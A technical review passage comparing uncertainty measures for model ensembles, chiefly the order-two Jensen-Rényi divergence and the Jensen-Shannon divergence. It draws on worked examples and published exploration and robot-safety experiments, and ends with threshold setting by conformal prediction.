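*Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler fix, taking the absolute value of the order-two score to measure disagreement among ten networks trained to imitate a robot's learned model of its own dynamics. The networks can predict standard deviations anywhere from e^(−20) to e, so nothing keeps their widths close together.

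Taking the absolute value turns a strongly negative score into a strong warning, which is better than letting it pass, but a score near zero stays near zero. In the table, two members predict ten coordinates and their predictions do not overlap, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.693 in every row.

| Ratio of standard deviations | Order-two score | Absolute value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
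| 1.2 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| 1.3 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 1.5 | −0.658 | 0.658 |
| 2.0 | −2.080 | 2.080 |

As the members' widths move apart, the absolute value of the score falls to zero and then rises again. It also has no upper bound. In ten dimensions, two members with equal means and a width ratio of 2 score 2.101, three times as much as two members of equal width that contradict each other completely. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is higher for the second pair.

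Yu and colleagues saw scores fall in some cases as the robot's commands moved further from the training data. They attribute this to shared errors, since all the networks imitate the same flawed model. A score passing through zero would produce the same dip, so the dip alone isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

### The score depends on the coordinates

A change of units does not affect either disagreement score, but a nonlinear change of coordinates, such as replacing a duration with its logarithm, changes the two scores differently.

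Suppose z = h(y), where h is smooth and one-to-one. The Shannon entropy of a prediction changes by the average of ln|h′(y)| under that prediction. Because the mixture is the average of the members, its entropy changes by the average of their changes. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the mixture's entropy minus the members' average entropy, therefore stays the same. At order two, ∫p(y)² dy becomes ∫p(y)²/|h′(y)| dy. The new factor gives some regions more weight than others and does not cancel.

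For example, two models predict how long a job will take, and each has a Gaussian prediction for the logarithm of the time with a standard deviation of 1. One has a median of 1 minute and the other a median of 55 minutes, so the means of the logarithms are δ = 4 apart. In logarithms this is the earlier case of two unit-variance models, with an order-two score of 0.675. In minutes, each overlap is multiplied by the average of e^(−x) over the region where the two predictions overlap, where x is the logarithm of the time. The score becomes

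ln 2 − ln[cosh(δ/2) + exp(−δ²/4)],

which is −0.637. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.633 either way. The models, the data and the disagreement are the same, and a choice between minutes and log-minutes decides whether the order-two score is close to its maximum or well below zero.

The score's dependence on coordinates is a problem for learned latent states because training determines those coordinates. Two encoders can carry the same information about the camera image but stretch the latent space differently, which would give different scores.

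For a single continuous outcome, replacing y by the mixture's probability of a value below y removes the problem. In these coordinates the mixture is uniform between 0 and 1 and has zero entropy at every order, so the Jensen-Rényi divergence equals the members' average Rényi divergence to the mixture, which is never negative. *Least kth-Order and Rényi Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) uses the name "Jensen-Rényi divergence" for this average. Readers who meet the name should check which of the two quantities the formula computes, because a proof that one is never negative does not apply to the other. The average divergence to the mixture has no closed formula for Gaussians at order two, since the mixture's density appears in the denominator.

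### Other orders, sampling and variance

At orders below one the score is never negative, but it errs in the opposite direction. For two Gaussians that do not overlap, the Jensen-Rényi divergence of order α is

ln 2 + ln cosh(½(1−α) ln r)/(1−α).

For two well-separated one-dimensional Gaussian members whose standard deviations differ by a factor of r = 13.9, the score is zero at order two and ln 3, or 1.099, at order 1/2. The second value is well above ln 2, the most disagreement two members can have. The score is independent of r only at order one. A lower order such as 1/2 also has no closed formula, and its score still depends on the coordinates, so anyone willing to sample would do better to estimate the Jensen-Shannon divergence itself. People adopted order two to avoid doing that sampling for thousands of candidate actions.

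The variance of the members' means, which is the epistemic part of the variance split, takes the least computation of the alternatives. It is never negative, needs no pairwise comparisons, and is unaffected by differences in predicted width. It is therefore zero when the members predict the same mean, even if their predicted noise levels differ tenfold. A gap of 0.1 between the means also contributes the same amount whether the outcome's noise is 0.01 or 10.

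Dividing by the noise fixes the last problem. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) approximates mutual information by comparing the variance of the means, V, with the members' average variance, W. Treating both the mixture and the members as Gaussian gives ½ ln(1 + V/W). For two members with unit variance and means 2 apart, this is 0.347, against a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.337. With means 4 apart it is 0.805, against 0.633, because the approximation has no upper bound. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* predicts that the two measures will roughly agree when the members are nearly Gaussian with roughly constant variance, and differ when predictions have several peaks, heavy tails or strongly varying noise.

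Seo and colleagues reject ensemble variance, arguing that it mixes random noise with lack of knowledge. The objection is fair for the variance of outcomes sampled from the members, but the variance of the members' means leaves out the noise they predict.

### Bounds built from pairwise distances

A more promising route uses Rényi divergence in place of Rényi entropy. Kolchinsky and Tracey (2017), in *Estimating Mixture Entropy with Pairwise Distances*, bound the Shannon entropy of a mixture using only distances between pairs of its components. Subtracting the members' average entropy gives an estimate of the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

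−(1/M) Σᵢ ln[(1/M) Σⱼ exp(−D(pᵢ‖pⱼ))].

The estimate is an upper bound on the Jensen-Shannon divergence if D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and a lower bound if D is the Chernoff distance, (1−α)D_α(pᵢ‖pⱼ) with α between 0 and 1.

The lower bound takes a few lines. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is minus the average of ln(p̄(y)/pᵢ(y)), over members i and outcomes y drawn from them. Let S(y) be the average of pⱼ(y)^(1−α) over the members, and split the ratio into two factors:

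p̄/pᵢ = [p̄/(pᵢ^α S)] × [S/pᵢ^(1−α)].

The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. The first factor averages to 1, so its average logarithm is at most zero. Likewise, the average logarithm of the second factor under member i is at most ln ∫ pᵢ^α S dy. That integral is the average over j of exp(−(1−α)D_α(pᵢ‖pⱼ)), which gives the bound.

When all the components have the same symmetric shape and differ only in position, order 1/2 gives the tightest Chernoff bound. Half the order-1/2 Rényi divergence is an old quantity, the Bhattacharyya distance, and for Gaussians it has a closed formula that is always finite. With two members the lower bound is then

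ln 2 − ln[1 + √E × Π(sech tᵢ)^½].

This is almost the order-two Jensen-Rényi formula. The important difference is that 1 replaces cosh(½Σtᵢ), the term that pushed the order-two score below zero. The bound cannot be negative, and it reaches ln 2 when the members do not overlap, whatever their widths. It never exceeds the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and it stays the same under any one-to-one change of coordinates because Rényi divergences do.

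For the members with equal means and a width ratio of 2 in ten dimensions, the true value is 0.524. It lies between the lower bound of 0.410 and the Kullback-Leibler upper bound of 0.673. The order-two score is −2.101.

The bounds are loose when the widths are equal, a case where the order-two score does well. For unit variances and means 2 apart, the lower and upper bounds are 0.219 and 0.566, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.337 and the order-two score is 0.380. The looseness can also change rankings. Suppose that, in two dimensions, one pair has equal widths and means 1.4 standard deviations apart in one coordinate, while a second pair has equal means but one member is twice as wide in both coordinates. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is higher for the first pair (0.198 against 0.173), as is the lower bound (0.115 against 0.105), but the upper bound is higher for the second (0.390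 against 0.374).

The pairwise formulas also require each member to predict a single Gaussian or another distribution with a closed-form distance. If each member predicts a mixture of Gaussians, the order-two formula still works, but the Bhattacharyya distance has no closed form.

### Tests of the pairwise estimators

*Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation in Regression Ensemble Models Using Pairwise-Distance Estimators* (Berry and Meger, 2023) used both bounds to choose training data. Most of its experiments used normalizing flows, which turn a Gaussian into a more complicated distribution through a learned one-to-one transformation. The five ensemble members share this transformation but have different input Gaussians. Berry and Meger can therefore compute disagreement among the Gaussians and use the result for the outputs. This is valid for the Jensen-Shannon divergence and its pairwise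 bounds because the shared transformation doesn't change them. The order-two Jensen-Rényi divergence would give different values for the Gaussians and the outputs.

They tested six problems, two with a single output and four simulated physical systems with 3 to 257 outputs. Training began with 100 or 200 examples, and each of 100 rounds added the 10 highest-scoring candidates. For the simulated systems, the training data came from random behaviour and the test data from expert behaviour, so the models had to predict situations unlike most of their training data. The table shows the root-mean-square error on the test data for the three largest problems, averaged over ten repetitions.

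| Way of choosing data | Hopper (11 outputs) | Ant (32 outputs) | Humanoid (257 outputs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.97 | 1.05 | 6.59 |
| Monte Carlo estimate | 0.32 | 1.01 | 10.71 |
| Kullback-Leibler bound | 0.30 | 1.06 | 3.40 |
| Bhattacharyya bound | 0.29 | 1.10 | 3.37 |

The pairwise estimators ran ten to a hundred times faster than Monte Carlo. On Hopper, Monte Carlo matched them once it had enough samples but never beat them. On Ant, no method was clearly better than random choice.

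The large gap on Humanoid reflects several effects. To save computing time, Berry and Meger scored only 100 candidates per round with Monte Carlo on Humanoid, compared with 10,000 for the pairwise methods. Their Monte Carlo estimate is also noisier than it needs to be, because it averages −ln p̄(y) over 1,000 draws and then subtracts the members' exact entropies. The log density of a Gaussian in d dimensions has variance d/2, so with 257 outputs the standard error is about 0.36 nats, while the score can be at most ln 5, or 1.609. Averaging ln(pₘ(y)/p̄(y)) over the same draws would cancel most of that noise.

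Even so, a purely noisy score should choose about as well as chance, and Monte Carlo did much worse than chance on Humanoid. So did four published selection methods that scored all 10,000 candidates, with errors of about 11. Noise alone therefore doesn't explain these results. Numerical rounding may have contributed to the Monte Carlo method's errors. Berry and Meger attribute the models' poor log-likelihoods on Humanoid to tiny likelihoods that the computer rounds to zero, and their Monte Carlo estimate uses the same likelihoods.

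They repeated the experiments with ensembles that output ordinary Gaussians, the setting in which robotics researchers use the order-two score. On Humanoid, the error was 4.84 with the Kullback-Leibler bound and 6.25 with the Bhattacharyya bound, compared with 10.57 for Monte Carlo and 10.17 for random choice. On Hopper, an older selection method, BatchBALD, did slightly better than either bound, with an error of 0.40 compared with 0.44 and 0.49.

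Berry and Meger accept that the bounds are biased but argue that this is harmless for choosing data, where only the ranking of candidates matters. The ranking held in their one-output problems. A robot that compares the score with a fixed threshold could also tolerate the bias if it calibrates the threshold on the same estimate. The number of Bhattacharyya distances grows with the square of the ensemble's size, as it does for the order-two formula, but an ensemble of five needs only 10.

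## Whether Rényi scores measure lack of knowledge

A disagreement score measures epistemic uncertainty only if a high value means that the learner has something to gain from new data. For the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a result from the theory of experiments shows that it does. This does not hold at other Rényi orders, and some critics doubt that even the Shannon version measures lack of knowledge.

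### What a learner can expect from one outcome

In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed choosing the experiment with the highest expected information gain. *Information Theory and Statistics* (2015) credits him with the first use of information theory to measure what an experiment adds in Bayesian statistics. The expected gain is the entropy of the experimenter's beliefs before the experiment, minus their entropy afterward, averaged over the possible results. With an ensemble, the beliefs are about which member is right, and the experiment is observing one outcome.

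A single result can leave the experimenter less sure than before. Suppose one model gives heads a probability of 0.9, another gives it 0.1, and both start out equally plausible. After one head, the first model has a probability of 0.9, and the entropy of the belief has fallen from 0.693 to 0.325 nats. If the next toss is a tail, the belief returns to 50/50 and the entropy to 0.693. *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (2011) notes that the observed gain, or drop in entropy, can be negative, while the average gain equals the average Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new belief from the old one. Before the second toss, both calculations give an expected gain of 0.146 nats. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) adds that the expected gain is zero only if the result is independent of the unknown quantity.

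Shannon's two-step rule, in this setting called the chain rule, connects the gain to disagreement. The joint uncertainty about model and outcome is the same whichever one learns first:

H(model) + H(outcome given model) = H(outcome) + H(model given outcome).

Each "given" term is an average. Moving one term across each way gives

H(outcome) − H(outcome given model) = H(model) − H(model given outcome).

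The left side is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and the right side is the expected information gain. Wimmer and colleagues observe that Houlsby and colleagues used this quantity to reduce uncertainty about the model, while later work uses it to measure uncertainty about the outcome. The two uses are interchangeable only because the quantity is symmetric in the model and the outcome.

The gain also works well as a reward for exploration. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) prove in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that such a bonus shrinks to zero as an agent becomes certain about its environment. A bonus that never shrank to zero would keep distorting the task the agent is supposed to learn.

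### The symmetry fails at order two

The certain model and the uniform model over nine outcomes, discussed above, have an order-two Jensen-Rényi divergence of exactly zero, but an observation can still help distinguish them. Outcome 1 has probability 5/9 under the mixture. Observing it makes the certain model nine times as likely as the uniform one, so the belief becomes 0.9 and 0.1, with an order-two entropy of 0.198 nats. Any other outcome rules out the certain model and leaves no entropy. The expected entropy after one observation is therefore 5/9 × 0.198 = 0.110 nats, down from 0.693, so the observation should reduce the order-two entropy over the models by 0.583 nats on average.

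| Quantity (nats) | Shannon | Order two |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the model, plus average entropy of the outcome given the model | 1.792 | 1.792 |
| Entropy of the outcome, plus average entropy of the model given the outcome | 1.792 | 1.209 |
| Entropy of the joint distribution | 1.792 | 1.281 |
| Disagreement about the outcome | 0.513 | 0 |
| Expected gain about the model | 0.513 | 0.583 |

With Rényi entropy of order two, the total depends on which of two things is learned first, and neither total equals the joint entropy. A learner that relied on the Jensen-Rényi divergence would skip an observation expected to remove most of its uncertainty about the models.

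The mismatch can also go the other way. An ensemble with equal weights starts with the highest possible entropy over its members, ln M, so the expected reduction is never negative at any order. With unequal weights, it can be negative. Suppose there are 100 candidate models and an observation with two equally likely results. One result proves model 1 right, and the other leaves all 100 equally plausible. Before the observation, model 1 must then have probability 0.505 and each of the others 0.005. This is the earlier 100-outcome example with models and outcomes swapped. The order-two entropy over the models rises on average from 1.357 to 2.303 nats, so the expected reduction is −0.946. The Jensen-Rényi divergence of the models' predictions, with the same weights, is 0.683. The Shannon versions of both quantities equal 0.665.

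A researcher could instead score inputs by the expected reduction in order-two entropy over the models. But if each model predicts a Gaussian, computing this score requires integrating a logarithm over outcomes, and it lacks the closed formula that is the usual reason for choosing order two.

### Is the Jensen-Rényi divergence "functionally equivalent"?

The exploration method MAX is based on expected information gain. Shyam and colleagues score a transition by the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the agent's belief about its environment after the transition from its belief before. They show that the average of this score over the predicted transitions is the Jensen-Shannon divergence of the predicted next states. MAX uses that divergence in discrete environments but replaces it with the order-two Jensen-Rényi divergence in continuous ones. Shyam and colleagues call this substitute "functionally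 equivalent", but their proof does not cover it.

An agent that seeks high scores needs only the right ranking, and "functionally equivalent" could mean that the two scores rank transitions alike. For two Gaussian members of equal width they do, because both scores rise with the distance between the means. With more members they need not, even in one dimension with equal widths. Consider ten members with unit variance:

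- If nine agree and the tenth predicts something far away, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.325 and the order-two score is 0.198.
- If five predict one mean and five predict another 1.5 away, the order-two score is 0.242. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is at most 0.223, because the mixture cannot have more Shannon entropy than a Gaussian of the same variance.

An agent using the order-two score would go to the second place, although it should expect to learn more at the first.

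The order-two score is a worse measure when members differ in width, because it can then be zero or negative even when a single outcome would show which model is right. MAX's rescaling limits this problem, but the members in the ten-member example already have equal widths. "Often similar for members of similar width" would be a fairer description than "functionally equivalent".

### Conflict and ignorance

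Wimmer and colleagues object to the Shannon measure itself, mutual information. They list properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have, one of which is being highest when the learner considers every possible distribution equally plausible, the usual way to represent complete ignorance. Mutual information lacks this property. For a coin, a learner who finds every bias from 0 to 1 equally plausible scores 0.28 bits. A learner who is sure that the coin always lands the same way, but doesn't know which, scores 1.00 bit and arguably knows much more. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures divergence or conflict, not ignorance.

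The objection also applies to every Rényi order above zero. The two certain models that make opposite predictions still get the maximum score, ln 2. The uniform belief has the same mixture but scores lower, because the score subtracts the average entropy of its members, which is positive.

| Belief about the coin | Order 1/2 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads or always tails | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
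| Every bias equally plausible | 0.122 | 0.193 | 0.264 | 0.386 |

Raising the order narrows the gap without closing it.

The natural defence of the Shannon score is that it measures the value of one more label. One toss does tell the learner more in the opposed case, because it settles everything there, whereas a single head reveals little about an unknown bias. The comparison changes if the learner expects many tosses, because they can never provide more than 0.693 nats in the opposed case but keep providing information about an unknown bias. The next table treats a whole sequence of tosses as one outcome, for a learner who starts with the uniform belief.

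| Tosses | Jensen-Shannon | Jensen-Rényi, order two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.193 | 0.264 |
| 2 | 0.330 | 0.423 |
| 4 | 0.522 | 0.521 |
| 7 | 0.716 | 0.263 |
| 10 | 0.854 | −0.318 |

From seven tosses on, the ignorant learner has the higher Shannon score, and that score keeps growing. So the Shannon score does reflect ignorance when computed over enough tosses. This defence fails for the order-two score, because each toss adds 0.429 nats to the average member's entropy, while the mixture still gives the all-heads and all-tails sequences a sizeable probability, which keeps its order-two entropy low.

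Another proposed property is that epistemic uncertainty should not change when a belief shifts without spreading out. Wimmer and colleagues compare a coin whose bias is known to lie between 0.3 and 0.7 with one whose bias is known to lie between 0.45 and 0.85, and report scores of 0.04 and 0.08 bits. Alamri and colleagues give 0.027 and 0.030 nats (0.039 and 0.043 bits), and direct calculation agrees with them. The property still fails, but by much less than first reported. At order two the scores are 0.051 and 0.040 nats, so the first belief, which is centred on a fair coin, scores higher. In this example, order two is closer to the intuition of Wimmer and colleagues, who think that if either belief should score higher, it is that one.

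They also question calculating epistemic uncertainty by subtracting aleatoric from total uncertainty. A learner with no data should have maximum total and epistemic uncertainty. If both are measured on the same scale, aleatoric uncertainty must then be zero, even for a fair coin. The Jensen-Rényi divergence uses the same subtraction, so it has the same problem.

In their image classification experiments, the aleatoric estimate should have approached its true value from below as training data grew, but in three of four cases it started high and fell. When they shrank images to 3 × 3 pixels, accuracy collapsed while epistemic uncertainty mostly stayed flat and very low. These problems come partly from the models rather than the measure. An ensemble and a Laplace approximation, which places a Gaussian distribution around the weights of one trained network, split the uncertainty very differently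 under the same formulas.

### Starting from the cost of a bad forecast

A different approach is to choose a loss function first and let it determine the measure. Under a proper loss, epistemic uncertainty is the saving a forecaster can expect from learning the true distribution before making the forecast. With the log-loss, this is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules*, work out the measures for three other losses, and each of their entropies is a Rényi entropy in disguise:

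| Loss | Entropy | In terms of Rényi entropy | Saving, certain and uniform models, n = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 1 − Σ p² | 1 − exp(−H₂) | 0.222 |
| Spherical | 1 − √(Σ p²) | 1 − exp(−H₂/2) | 0.089 |
| Zero-one | 1 − max p | 1 − exp(−H_∞) | 0 |

These losses rank single predictions exactly as Rényi entropies of order two and infinity do, but the saving is never negative. The zero in the last row also has a sensible meaning, unlike the zero of the Jensen-Rényi score. Outcome 1 is a best guess under both models, so learning which model is right does not improve the chance of guessing correctly.

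Rényi entropy has a proper loss of its own wherever it is concave. The loss for a forecast q when outcome y occurs is

ℓ_α(q, y) = H_α(q) + (α/(1−α)) × [q(y)^(α−1) / Σ q^α − 1].

The bracket averages to zero under q, so the expected loss of an honest forecast is H_α(q). At these orders, the Jensen-Rényi divergence is the expected reduction in this loss. The loss shows what a user accepts by choosing an order. Suppose a robot collides after one model had forecast a 1% chance of collision and another 0.01%.

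| Forecast chance of collision | Loss, order 1/2 | Loss, order 1 | Loss, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.3 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.01% | 98.0 | 9.2 | 2.0 |

The order-two loss hardly distinguishes the two forecasts, so the order-two score for the two collision models is only 0.0000005 nats, against a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.0032. For two coins with heads probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the order-two score is larger than the Jensen-Shannon divergence, at 0.039 against 0.020. A learner that uses order two on yes-or-no questions would focus on doubts about probabilities near 50/50 and treat rare dangers as settled. With three or more outcomes, order two has no proper loss, so the score is not an expected reduction in loss.

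The spherical loss suggests a repair for Gaussian members. Writing Oᵢⱼ for the overlap of members i and j, as before, the score

2 ln[(1/M) Σᵢ √Oᵢᵢ] − ln[(1/M²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Oᵢⱼ]

uses only quantities that the order-two formula already needs. It is the mixture's order-two entropy minus a different average of the members' entropies, which the information theorist Suguru Arimoto proposed in the 1970s. It cannot be negative or exceed ln M, and it is zero only when the members agree. But it still shrinks when the widths differ. Two members that do not overlap in ten dimensions, one twice as wide as the other, score 0.061, where the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.693.

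Partly in answer to Wimmer's criticism, Hofman and colleagues also assume that the forecaster uses a randomly drawn member's prediction instead of the mixture, which turns the measure into an average pairwise divergence. The objection about conflict still applies. For the coin, the Brier version gives 0.333 to the uniform belief and 1 to the opposed pair, and the log-loss version gives 0.5 and infinity. Hofman and colleagues' alternative for learners who hold a set of possible distributions, without probabilities over them, does better. It is the largest divergence between any two distributions in the set. The set of all biases contains both extremes, so complete ignorance scores at least as high as the opposed pair.

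### A grid of measures and the Rényi cross-entropy

Schweighofer and colleagues define nine uncertainty measures, one for each pairing of a predictor with a stand-in for the unknown true model. The predictor can be one chosen model, the mixture or a randomly drawn member. The stand-in can be one model, the mixture or each member in turn. In each measure, total uncertainty is a cross-entropy, meaning the average surprise under the stand-in when outcomes follow the predictor. It equals the predictor's entropy plus its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the stand-in. The usual Shannon split uses a random member as the predictor and the mixture as the stand-in.

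Schweighofer and colleagues extend the grid to other orders through a Rényi cross-entropy, which has two definitions in the literature. They adopt H_α(p) + D_α(p‖q), which keeps the epistemic part nonnegative in all nine cells, but there is no longer a single total to divide. When the mixture stands in for the true distribution, the Shannon total is the same whether the mixture or a random member predicts. For the certain and uniform models at n = 9, it is 1.611 nats in both cases. At order two, the total is 1.099 nats if the mixture predicts and 1.686 nats if a random member does.

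The other definition of Rényi cross-entropy is (1/(1−α)) ln Σ p(y) q(y)^(α−1), which at order two is −ln Σ p(y)q(y). This definition can make the epistemic part negative. If the predictor gives heads a probability of 0.6 and the stand-in is certain of heads, the order-two cross-entropy is 0.511 nats, less than the predictor's order-two entropy of 0.654 nats.

Schweighofer and colleagues tested the Shannon versions of the grid with ten-member ensembles on image classification. The best measure for spotting errors depended on which model made the predictions. For detecting images from unfamiliar datasets, an epistemic measure was best in only one of 16 pairings, and total or aleatoric uncertainty usually did better. When they chose training examples from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, every epistemic measure they tried did worse than the entropy of the mixture. On MNIST, a simpler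 dataset of handwritten digits, mutual information was the best epistemic measure and about as good as that entropy. These results weaken the case that disagreement scores of any order detect lack of knowledge.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri and colleagues defend the Shannon terms but not the name "epistemic". They take the expected loss of forecasting the true distribution when outcomes follow the models' predictions. For a proper loss, this splits into the models' average entropy, their disagreement and a third term called grounding, the divergence of the mixture from the truth. With the log-loss, the first two terms are the Shannon split.

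On this account, the requirements of Wimmer and colleagues are restrictions on the choice of loss. Keeping disagreement constant when beliefs shift requires a squared-error loss, while heavily penalizing forecasts of events that cannot happen requires another loss, such as the log-loss. By the same reasoning, a Rényi score is legitimate only if its user can defend the loss behind it.

The formula for disagreement also contains nothing about learning, so Alamri and colleagues do not call it reducible without specifying what the learner will receive, such as more data or a larger model. They tested this on a problem with two input features and known true probabilities, repeating each run 100 times. A neural network trained on few examples was overconfident, and more data made it more uncertain while bringing it closer to the truth. A logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary,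 stayed more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted, however much data it had. Very small neural networks had the same excess uncertainty, which would normally count as aleatoric, but widening the networks removed it.

Yusuf Sale and colleagues, whom Alamri and colleagues discuss, reply that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty still holds in such cases if the researcher first states what may change. That settles the terminology, but the grounding term is still missing at every Rényi order. If five models all put the chance of a collision at 1% and the true chance is 20%, their disagreement is zero at every order.

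## Experiments in exploration and robot safety

During training, a robot can seek out situations where its models disagree, because it has the most to learn there, but once it is in use, it can avoid those situations because its predictions there are unreliable. Researchers have used the order-two Jensen-Rényi divergence for both purposes, and most of their systems worked. However, none of the four studies below compared the order-two score with its Shannon counterpart while keeping everything else the same.

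### Planning towards disagreement

When MAX appeared in 2018, most exploration methods were reactive. The agent came across something new by accident, received a bonus reward for it, and then learned to go back. Shyam and colleagues point out that the agent later has to unlearn the bonus, which wastes time. MAX instead plans ahead, using the ensemble as a simulator to search for actions whose predicted results the models disagree about, with disagreement as the only reward. It then tries those actions in the real environment and retrains the models on what happens.

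The first test was a chain of 50 states. The agent starts near the left end and has 59 steps per episode to move left or right. In about half of the states the two actions are swapped, so always choosing "right" does not lead to the far end. There are 100 transitions to discover, two for each state. MAX, using an ensemble of three neural networks, had tried all of them after about 15 episodes. Two versions of DQN, a standard algorithm that learns how valuable each action is, had tried 40% after 60 episodes. One added a bonus for first visits, and the other followed a randomly chosen value estimate in each episode.

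The gap is large, but planning explains most of it. The competing methods had no model to plan with, and they were also trying to collect the chain's rewards, which MAX ignored. The experiment also didn't test Rényi entropy, because the networks' predictions were categorical and MAX scored them with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The order-two score would probably have worked about as well, since its values are similar. If three models are each certain of the next state, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 nats when they all agree, 0.637 when they split two against one, and 1.099 when they all differ. The order-two score is 0, 0.588 and 1.099 in the same cases.

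Shyam and colleagues also tested whether randomness would distract the agent. They changed the leftmost state so that either action had an equal chance of leaving the agent there or moving it one state to the right. MAX still explored the chain, but more slowly. The networks had trained on only a few conflicting outcomes of the random transition, so their predictions disagreed. This is epistemic uncertainty, since more data would remove it, but the agent gains little by removing it, and a different entropy would not have solved this problem.

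### The order-two score against variance

MAX used the order-two score in continuous environments, with 32 networks that each predicted a Gaussian. In one of them, a simulated four-legged robot explored a U-shaped maze. Shyam and colleagues compared MAX with four alternatives:

| Method | Plans with the ensemble | Seeks |
|---|---|---|
| MAX | yes | order-two Jensen-Rényi divergence |
| TVAX | yes | variance of simulated trajectories |
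| JDRX | no | order-two Jensen-Rényi divergence |
| PERX | no | prediction error |
| Random | no | nothing |

MAX reached the far end of the maze in 40 episodes (12,000 steps), by which time the reactive methods, JDRX and PERX, were about halfway. TVAX, which plans using variance, also explored faster than both. Since JDRX uses the Rényi score without planning, this suggests that planning mattered more than the score.

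MAX was still noticeably faster than TVAX. Shyam and colleagues attribute this partly to TVAX's inability to separate random noise from lack of knowledge, which is plausible because they had added noise to the robot's movements. But the two methods also differ in other ways. TVAX measures how far whole simulated trajectories spread apart, while MAX compares predictions made from the same state. Shyam and colleagues also tuned the weight of the reward for random actions separately for each method, choosing 0.02 for MAX and 0.2 for TVAX. MAX's variance rescaling makes its score depend mainly on the distance between the predicted means, so its lead over TVAX may have little to do with Rényi entropy.

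Shyam and colleagues used a second environment, a simulated two-legged runner called the "half cheetah", to test whether the data collected during exploration were useful. They trained models on the data and then used the models to teach the runner to run and to flip. Random exploration was enough for running, but flipping required directed exploration, and the planning methods did best overall. In the maze, none of the methods produced models good enough to plan a useful route, even with larger networks and longer training, so visiting every part of an environment does not guarantee a usable model of it.

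Kim, Mun and colleagues (2023) compared scores more cleanly in *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics*. They simulated a Land Rover on a large flat area and trained five networks to predict its forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn. The controller simulated 5,000 candidate one-second sequences of steering and speed commands and favoured those with a low penalty. The penalty rose if the car left the area or strayed from 50 km/h, and fell by 100 times the order-two score. After every 30 seconds of driving, the networks trained on the new data.

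One baseline used the same controller and the same weight of 100 but replaced the order-two score with the variance of five random outcomes, one drawn from each network's prediction. Another baseline used the order-two score but looked only one step ahead, and a third added random noise to the commands.

The random and order-two methods covered ranges of states and commands of about the same size, and both covered more than the variance method. But the order-two method collected the most data on drifting, in which the car slides sideways through a turn. Kim and colleagues then tested the networks on a racetrack with five sharp corners, with no reward or penalty for uncertainty. The networks from the order-two method completed the most laps, while those from the one-step method never completed one. The networks from the variance method improved at first but got worse after about 100 rounds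 of data collection. Kim and colleagues suggest that the variance method kept collecting similar data from ordinary driving, where noise made the variance high.

This is good evidence against using the sampled variance as a reward for exploration, although Kim and colleagues trained every method with one fixed random seed. It is weaker evidence for Rényi entropy, because the sampled variance is an especially poor baseline. Suppose each of five networks predicts a variance of 1. If their means agree, five draws have an expected variance of 1. If their means have a variance of 0.25, the expected variance is 1.25. But a variance estimated from five Gaussian draws has a standard deviation of about 71% of its expected value, so it is hard to tell the two cases apart from a single estimate. The order-two score involves no sampling, and it is exactly zero in the first case and positive in the second.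 The variance of the networks' means is also zero in the first case and positive in the second, but Kim and colleagues did not test it.

### Avoiding uncertainty after training

Kim and colleagues used the same networks for exploration and for deployment, when the car should avoid uncertain situations. For deployment they went back to the sampled variance as the score, because a driver should avoid unpredictable ground whatever the cause. If the networks have learned that a patch of ground throws the car around at random, they will agree with each other, and the disagreement score will be low.

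They tested this on a simulated off-road course with bumps, rough ground and trees, giving the networks a map of the terrain's height. One controller ignored uncertainty, and another added a cost proportional to the variance. A third used the same cost and added a penalty, as large as the one for a collision, whenever the variance exceeded a threshold. The controller that ignored uncertainty drove over large bumps and eventually overturned the car. The one with only the proportional cost avoided some bumps but not the largest. The third slowed down and went around it.

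| Treatment of uncertainty | Peak roll rate (rad/s) | Peak roll acceleration (rad/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 2.46 | 30.67 |
| Proportional cost | 2.06 | 33.97 |
| Proportional cost and threshold penalty | 1.56 | 18.37 |

Kim and colleagues also report vertical motion, but the velocity and acceleration columns in their table are probably swapped, since it lists a peak vertical velocity of 28 metres per second for a car with a target speed of about 8.

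These results support hard thresholds, but they are not evidence for the Jensen-Rényi divergence, which the deployed controllers did not use.

### Setting a threshold with conformal prediction

If the threshold is too low, the robot treats ordinary situations as dangerous and gets little done, but if it is too high, the robot misses real dangers. Seo and colleagues set theirs with conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs only a sample of scores from familiar situations.

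The method relies on ranks. Suppose an engineer has 100 recorded scores and a new score comes from the same source. If the 101 scores are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 101. It has at least a 96/101 chance, or 95.05%, of being no higher than the 96th smallest recorded score. Setting the alarm threshold at that recorded score limits the false alarm rate to 5%, whatever the distribution of the scores.

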